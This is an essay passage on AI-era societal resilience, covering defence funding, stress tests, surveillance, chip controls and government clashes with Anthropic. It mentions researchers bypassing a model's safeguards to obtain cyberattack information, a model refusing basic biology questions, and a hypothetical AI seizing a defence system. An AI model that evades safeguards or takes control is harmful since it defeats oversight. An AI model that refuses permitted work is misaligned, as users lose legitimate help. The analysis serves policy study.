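The largest recent commitment is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which promises $1 billion of subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, with training and support, for organisations such as water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks. OpenAI wants them to use this access within six months, starting in the United States. The programme includes a trial in which MS-ISAC would help public bodies check and repair the flaws they find. OpenAI separately offers verified US government bodies half-price access to some of the same models.

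Anthropic's Project Glasswing includes up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. This fund is also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

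The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, funds resilience work in biology as well as computing. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants. It expects to spend $25 billion in the years ahead on resilience and curing diseases, without saying how much will go to each.

| Funder | Sum | What it provides |
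|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Model access, training and support |
| Anthropic | Up to $135 million | Model credits |
| Anthropic | $4 million | Donations to open-source organisations |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Resilience grants |
| UK government, 2025 | £1 billion | A biosecurity centre, mainly for animal diseases |
| UK government, 2026 | £210 million | Security of public services |
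| European Commission, 2025 | €145.5 million | Cybersecurity, including for hospitals |

The sums are not directly comparable. Credits help people find flaws and draft repairs, but they can't pay a technician's salary or replace an old machine. They also probably cost the company that gives them less than their face value, and may win it customers. Anthropic promised about 34 times as much in credits as in donations, although the open-source projects already had far more reported flaws than their maintainers could repair. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure operators have long lacked staff and time as well as money.

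The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI announced the programme on the same day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model the company itself rates "Critical" for hacking ability.

The gap between promises and need is easier to see in biology. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed to spend $31.1 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, including an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. In 2021 the White House had put the cost of an American programme at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. If the OpenAI Foundation gave half of its $25 billion to pandemic defence over ten years, it would give $1.25 billion a year, or 4 per cent of the global estimate. Neither estimate allowed for many people releasing diseases deliberately.

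No comparable estimate exists for cybersecurity. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that organisations would spend $213 billion on security in 2025, but rich companies account for much of that. A thousandth of it, spent on the clinics and water systems that are easiest to break into, might do more good per dollar than current spending does on average.

Bernardi and colleagues also make a comparison with climate policy, where about 27 per cent of finance goes to adapting to the damage. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. OpenAI's $1 billion is less than a third of 1 per cent of that.

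Poor countries have received little of this money. Rich countries have a selfish reason to help, since an undetected disease in one country will soon reach others. OpenAI says it intends to extend its programme to partner countries, but a clinic without reliable electricity needs a generator more urgently than a security model.

### What stress tests and exercises have missed

Bank regulators have the most developed way to test whether a system can bear losses. They imagine a recession, estimate each bank's losses, and check whether its capital stays above a minimum. In its 2025 test, the US Federal Reserve assumed 10 per cent unemployment and a 33 per cent fall in house prices. The 22 banks tested would together have lost about $550 billion, but all would have stayed above the minimum. Banks with larger projected losses must hold more capital.

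But a bank can pass a stress test and still fail soon afterwards. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Actual rates then rose quickly, and the resulting bond losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That bank was not yet subject to the test.

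Pandemic exercises have often found real problems. In 2016 Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe flu outbreak and showed that the country was not ready for one. The National Audit Office later found that officials had fully dealt with only eight of its 22 lessons by June 2020. Because the exercise simulated flu, it included little on mass testing or lockdowns, and the official Covid inquiry concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". An American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, exposed shortages of protective equipment and confusion about who was in charge, but Covid arrived a few months later, before anyone had fixed these problems.

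Cyber exercises have a similar limitation. In August 2020, the American exercise Cyber Storm rehearsed attacks on the internet's core services. By then, real intruders had entered the networks of several government agencies through a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds, and nobody discovered them until December. An exercise like this can show how people respond to an attack they know about, but not whether they would notice one.

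The European Central Bank came closer to testing real defences in 2024. It told 109 banks to assume that an attack had got past every safeguard and damaged their main databases. Most only answered a questionnaire about how they would respond, but 28 also had to carry out a recovery test, which is better evidence.

Some exercises have simulated more than one attack at once. In May 2000 the American exercise TOPOFF combined a release of plague in Denver with a chemical attack in New Hampshire, while a linked exercise simulated a radiological attack near Washington. In the simulation, Denver's hospitals soon ran short of staff and antibiotics, and after four days estimates of deaths ranged from 950 to more than 2,000. None of the exercises described here has tested how ordinary institutions would handle several AI-aided attacks at once. TOPOFF did not involve AI, and the AI Security Institute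 tested AI hackers without any defenders to oppose them.

### What a useful test would measure

An alternative to running an exercise is to score countries on their capacities. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and then identifying the capacities that should produce it. Such scores could show where to invest, but they need checking against real events. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both then had many more Covid deaths per person than most rich countries.

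A test of robustness would have to specify the acceptable losses, the number of attackers and their abilities, how many attack at once, and how long the test lasts. To test its defences against cyberattacks, a region could build isolated copies of the computer systems used by its twelve hospitals, benefits office and water company. Isolation matters because the Hugging Face break-in began as a test. Separate teams of attackers would each get the same budget and the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The defenders would have only the staff and tools they have in an ordinary week.

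The organisers would start with one attack and keep doubling the number until losses passed the limit. They would record how long staff took to notice each attack and restore essential services, how many patients had to go elsewhere, and how many genuine benefit claims went unpaid. Finding the breaking point is more informative than a pass because it shows where the defences fail. If the region copes with four attacks but not eight because everyone calls the same repair team, officials know what to buy next and can repeat the test to see whether the purchase helped.

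Officials can test the parts of a country's disease response separately, since they can't release a disease to test the whole. They can send disguised orders to DNA suppliers, add harmless genetic markers to sewage to see how soon laboratories notice, and time how long a factory takes to switch to a new vaccine. They then have to combine the results in a model, and they should assume that some parts will fail together.

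*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to prepare for unknown incidents. Test organisers could reduce this problem by paying attackers for methods the defenders didn't expect and by hiding the date and type of attack from the defenders, but they can't test defences against a weapon that nobody has invented.

Testing would also require many trials. A defence with a 5 per cent chance of failing each time has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 59 independent trials in a row. A tester therefore needs 59 straight successes to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 5 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. A hospital could practise restoring its backups 59 times over several years, but a country can't run that many full-scale exercises.

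Any probability for a whole society therefore depends on a model, which is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers. They argue that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise theory. Tests of the parts would supply some of that record. If a region fails a test against eight attackers, the test shows that it isn't robust against that many, even without a reliable overall probability.

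A government that runs such tests will want to keep the details from attackers, but complete secrecy would let it hide its failures. It could give independent auditors full access, and publish the breaking point along with the deadline for repairing each weakness.

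## Can many bad actors be restrained without concentrating power?

A region that can't cope with eight cyberattacks at once can hire another repair team and run the test again. But if an attack could kill millions and nobody has a defence against it, somebody has to stop the attackers while they are still preparing. The attackers could be almost anyone, so whoever has that job must be able to watch everyone and overrule anyone. Keeping anyone from having that kind of power is largely why some people prefer a world of many rivals.

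### Watching everyone

Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world is preventive policing of individuals and strong global governance of states. To illustrate the policing, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom doesn't propose building this today, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant. Buterin, who opposes seeking safety through central control, cites the scenario as an extreme case of that approach.

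Even this much surveillance might not be enough. Suppose the software monitors 8 billion people, 8,000 of whom are planning a catastrophic attack, and it flags 99 per cent of the plotters and one in 10,000 innocent people. The police then have about 808,000 people to investigate, 99 per cent of them innocent. The software also misses 80 plotters, which is far too many if one success is enough for a catastrophe. The authorities could lower the threshold for flagging people, but then they would have to investigate many more innocent people.

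In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that if everyone had superintelligent AI, the authorities would need to know what every computer and workshop was doing. Factories and computers will keep getting smaller and more efficient, so people could make a weapon or a stronger AI at a small site underground, under the sea or in orbit. Herd fears that such surveillance is becoming feasible, because AI can already infer people's intentions by combining public information.

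A milder arrangement would let everyone have fairly powerful AI while a few actors with stronger AI prevented superweapons. Herd objects that those few could use their AI against everyone else whenever they liked. He considers whether the weaker AIs would work like privately owned guns, which can't defeat an army but may make oppression harder. He doubts it, because a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't depend on anyone's loyalty and could control the news so well that acts of resistance inspired nobody. The weaker AIs might then affect only how much force the ruler had to use.

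Herd describes AI that can invent weapons. To stop the attacks that today's agents might assist, the authorities need to watch far fewer things, such as suppliers of synthetic DNA.

### Armour or police?

Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves" rests partly on feasibility. He argues that universal surveillance needs a hegemon to run it. Without one, it runs into the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rivals feel less safe. A country that could see into every foreign laboratory would also know which ones to bomb, so other countries would hide their laboratories or arm themselves. A powerful AI might also take over a central defence system and use it to attack.

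Kokotajlo, who made the comparison with murder and body armour, thinks people should decide case by case. He counts superintelligence among the threats that armour can't protect against.

A useful first question in each case is whether defenders can block or absorb the attack without knowing who is behind it. If they can't, the next question is whether it is acceptable for the police to wait until after the first successful attack.

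| Threat | What armour can do | What is left for the police |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | Block most of them, once users install repairs | Catch repeat offenders afterwards |
| Fraud and floods of false claims | Make each attempt cost more | Catch the organisers afterwards |
| An airborne disease about as contagious as early Covid | Slow it until a vaccine is ready | Stop dangerous orders of materials beforehand |
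| A disease that spreads through food, water or insects | Limit the damage somewhat | Stop it beforehand |
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Very little | Find the large data centres beforehand |
| A weapon nobody has foreseen | Little, except by luck | Stop it beforehand, without knowing what to look for |

Early policing gives the authorities much less power when it covers a few places than when it covers everyone. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners can be required to admit inspectors without anyone listening to private conversations. The worst case is an unforeseen weapon, because the authorities don't know which places to police, and this is the case Bostrom and Herd mainly have in mind.

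Better defences can reduce the number of actors a government has to monitor. Suppose 5,000 laboratories could make a disease that would overwhelm a country's present defences. If cleaner air and faster vaccines cut the number to 200, inspectors could visit all 200 openly, under a published law, and leave the other 4,800 alone. Better defences also allow a society to safely let everyone have more capable AI.

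### Limits on chips and models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were still at their recorded locations.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their supplier regularly authorises them.

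Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to agree that nobody may publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Researchers with a good reason could still use such a model through its developer after an identity check. Developers would protect their closed models against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against rival superpowers. Keeping out a superpower could take years, and excluding foreign researchers would drive away much of the talent that American companies rely on.

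These measures would create new powers. Whoever authorises each chip separately could cut off any customer, including a newspaper or an ally that had caused offence. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. So would a rule that chips keep running during the appeal, though that delay would also help a real terrorist.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to stop a state from dominating the others. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI would hold back because it expected its rivals to hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They think this situation already exists, and propose making it safer by having states agree on the steps of escalation and put data centres far from cities. Sagan's stories of false alarms are still a reason to worry, because a state might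 bomb a project it had misunderstood.

Such deterrence protects superpowers from one another, but it doesn't protect citizens from their own government if it uses AI against them without alarming its rivals. The plan would therefore leave power divided among a few states, while ordinary people might have less of it than before.

Keeping track of chips also can't stop someone from using a home computer to run a model that is already public. Hendrycks and colleagues say nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution, and they want governments to use the time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

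### Three signatures a week

Buterin has suggested that every industrial AI chip should need three new signatures each week to keep running. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could stop all the chips or none of them, but couldn't punish one company or quietly exempt an army. In an emergency, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. Buterin would turn to this only if liability rules weren't enough.

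The scheme gives each signer a veto. Suppose each signer has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as blackmail. If chips need all three signatures, the chance of a needless shutdown that year is about 14 per cent. If any two were enough, the chance would be about 0.7 per cent.

But the looser rule works less well in a real emergency. If each signer has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure and signing, the chips would keep running 0.1 per cent of the time under the strict rule and 2.8 per cent under the looser one. The choice between the rules depends on whether people fear a needless shutdown more than a failed one.

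A country that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out. Buterin expects random inspections to catch this, but he also considers armies the most likely source of an AI disaster, and armies are good at keeping inspectors out. In a later essay, he says armies will push hard for exemptions from hardware treaties and must not get them.

Another drawback of the all-or-nothing design is that a shutdown would take away the large models that defend hospitals, while criminals who run small models at home would keep theirs, since the scheme exempts consumer computers. The scheme is a reasonable precaution against a runaway AI in a data centre, but it would do little to restrain many gangs. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

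### Monitoring that no one can read alone

AI companies can deter some attackers by watching how customers use their models. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to misuse an American model. The officer may as well try if the model can only refuse, but has much more to lose if the request might expose the whole plan.

A company can't do this if it promises to keep no customer data. Barak would let AI monitors read the data, with exact instructions about what they may report, strict limits on how long the company keeps anything, and no access for humans. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that, in inspections between states, an AI could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project was obeying the rules, so that no foreign inspector could learn its secrets. Herd hopes that encryption might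 make even a worldwide panopticon tolerable, if AIs that anyone could verify answered questions about security and kept everything else private.

When an alarm requires a human to look at the evidence, several authorities can share the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is 42. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and gives a different point on it to each of three authorities:

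- a court gets the point (1, 49);
- a legislature gets the point (2, 56);
- a privacy regulator gets the point (3, 63).

Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the axis. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no information about the key.

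This prevents one authority from spying alone, but two could still agree to spy together. Three agencies that answer to the same president are hardly independent, so the key-holders should include someone the government can't dismiss, such as a judge or a member of the opposition. Encryption also doesn't limit what the AI is told to report. If the authorities add "organising a protest" to the list, the AI will find protesters without anyone reading a private message. The list should therefore be public, and only a legislature should be able to extend it. People would also need a way to check that the AI in use is the one the public has approved.

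None of this covers an open-weight model on a private computer. The authorities would have to install monitoring on the computer itself, which is close to making its owner wear a freedom tag.

### An agreement between states

Kokotajlo concedes that the international regulation he prefers would create a hegemon of sorts, but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one, and he doesn't consider that dangerous. He thinks such regulation could work even if attack generally beats defence. Noah Weinberger, a student with a background in political science, replied that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto any binding decision. He thought that unless this changed, a binding treaty on AGI was a long way off, and agreements among middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely.

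Countries don't need the Security Council to make a treaty. They negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty elsewhere, and each then decided whether to join. Weinberger's objection applies more to enforcement, because permanent members can veto any attempt to punish them, and two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. Like the right to withhold a signature, the veto prevents the Council from oppressing its strongest members but also from restraining them.

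Barak is open to a verified pause in AI development but warns that inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes AI more powerful. A company might also disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of an old one. Inspections strict enough to catch this could concentrate power. A pause might also protect the leading companies, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.

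Some terms would spread power rather than concentrate it. Barak was pleasantly surprised that Plan A, the hopeful scenario by Kokotajlo's group, includes complete openness about research and wide access to AI. If everyone can see the research, nobody has to trust a single inspectorate, though openness also helps anyone who wants to break the rules.

Buterin wants the same limits for everyone. He contrasts this with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States gain a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. Under that plan, one country would for some time hold the overwhelming power that a treaty ought to prevent, and other countries would have only its promise to stop there.

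### AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Every option so far gives some authority more power over other people, so someone has to oversee that authority. Barak observes that the US executive branch has adopted AI much faster than Congress or the courts, and that existing laws didn't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying anonymous people on a large scale. He would give strong AI to the press, ordinary citizens, and the bodies that oversee the government.

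An AI auditor has some advantages over a human one. Officials can't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of documents, because the AI can read them all. It can also see more secret material than any human auditor, since its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

Barak doesn't want an AI that decides for itself to leak secrets or resist orders, as a human whistleblower might. An AI in a secret facility often lacks the context to recognise a plot, because it can't go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news. He also thinks it's undemocratic for companies to build AIs that would overrule elected governments. Democratic institutions should decide what AI does in government and who checks it.

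The auditor's weak point is its access to records. A tax office could give it incomplete files. An executive that chose the auditor's model could also pick one that overlooks abuses. Legislatures should therefore buy their own AI from a supplier of their choice, and the law should make it a crime to withhold records from it. Legislators might misuse the auditor too, for example by searching every official's messages for something embarrassing. A rule that confines each search to a stated subject would limit this. If a majority in the legislature supports the abuse, even a perfect audit will change nothing unless the press can publish it and voters can act on it.

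If oversight of governments works, people can more safely give governments the narrow powers needed to stop attackers, though oversight doesn't stop an attacker by itself.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government clashed twice with Anthropic over who may limit an AI model. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government's position, as eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* summarises it, was that a private company's rules shouldn't constrain military policy.

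The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

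That ability also lets a company refuse to help a government spy on its citizens. Barak thinks Congress should set such limits, since nobody elected Anthropic. This seems right in the long term. But he also says the law hasn't caught up with AI, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits in practice. It is a weak one, because the government can turn to another supplier.

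### The suspension of Claude Fable

The second clash is what Herd calls the government shutdown of Fable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic gives these details in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

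The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, explains that under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. To keep the models available, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them.

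Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had got Fable to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack.

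On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added stricter safeguards, and Fable returned the next day. Some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and handled routine coding worse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as "a fragile truce".

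Herd treats the episode as evidence that governments won't allow everyone to have the most capable AI. The episode shows that one government was willing to intervene within days, but it is weaker evidence that such restrictions will last, because Fable was back on sale worldwide 19 days after the order.

The order also worked only because one company ran the model on computers it controlled. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. A power like this therefore restricts the developers who are easiest to supervise the most.

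The process was a poor safeguard against abuse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters that require a licence for particular exports, but it had never sent one this broad. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Without the published reasons, nobody outside the government could tell whether they were right.

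Emergency orders can be fast and still have limits. The law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but make the order lapse after a week unless a judge who has seen the evidence renews it. Officials could publish the general reason right away and the technical details once developers have fixed the problem. The law could also require them to test rival models for the same weakness. If other models had it too, as Anthropic claimed, a ban on one company's products would have been hard to defend.

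### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the *Reason* magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

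A ban on superintelligence that everyone obeyed would avoid the choice between one owner and many. But it would give whoever interprets its list of precursor traits the power to close almost any AI company or spare a friendly one. Congress could reduce that power by defining the traits through published tests and letting companies challenge decisions in court.

Whether a ban covers the government's own projects matters even more. Buterin warns that safety rules exempt the armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, by default. A ban with that exemption would let only the armed forces build a superintelligence. For anyone whose main fear is concentrated power, that would be worse than no ban. A purely American ban would also need a treaty, because China would otherwise be free to continue.

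In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. It would leave officials less discretion, but they would still have to decide where ordinary research ends. AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, so lawmakers would have to limit how much it may do, and inspectors would need a way to measure that.
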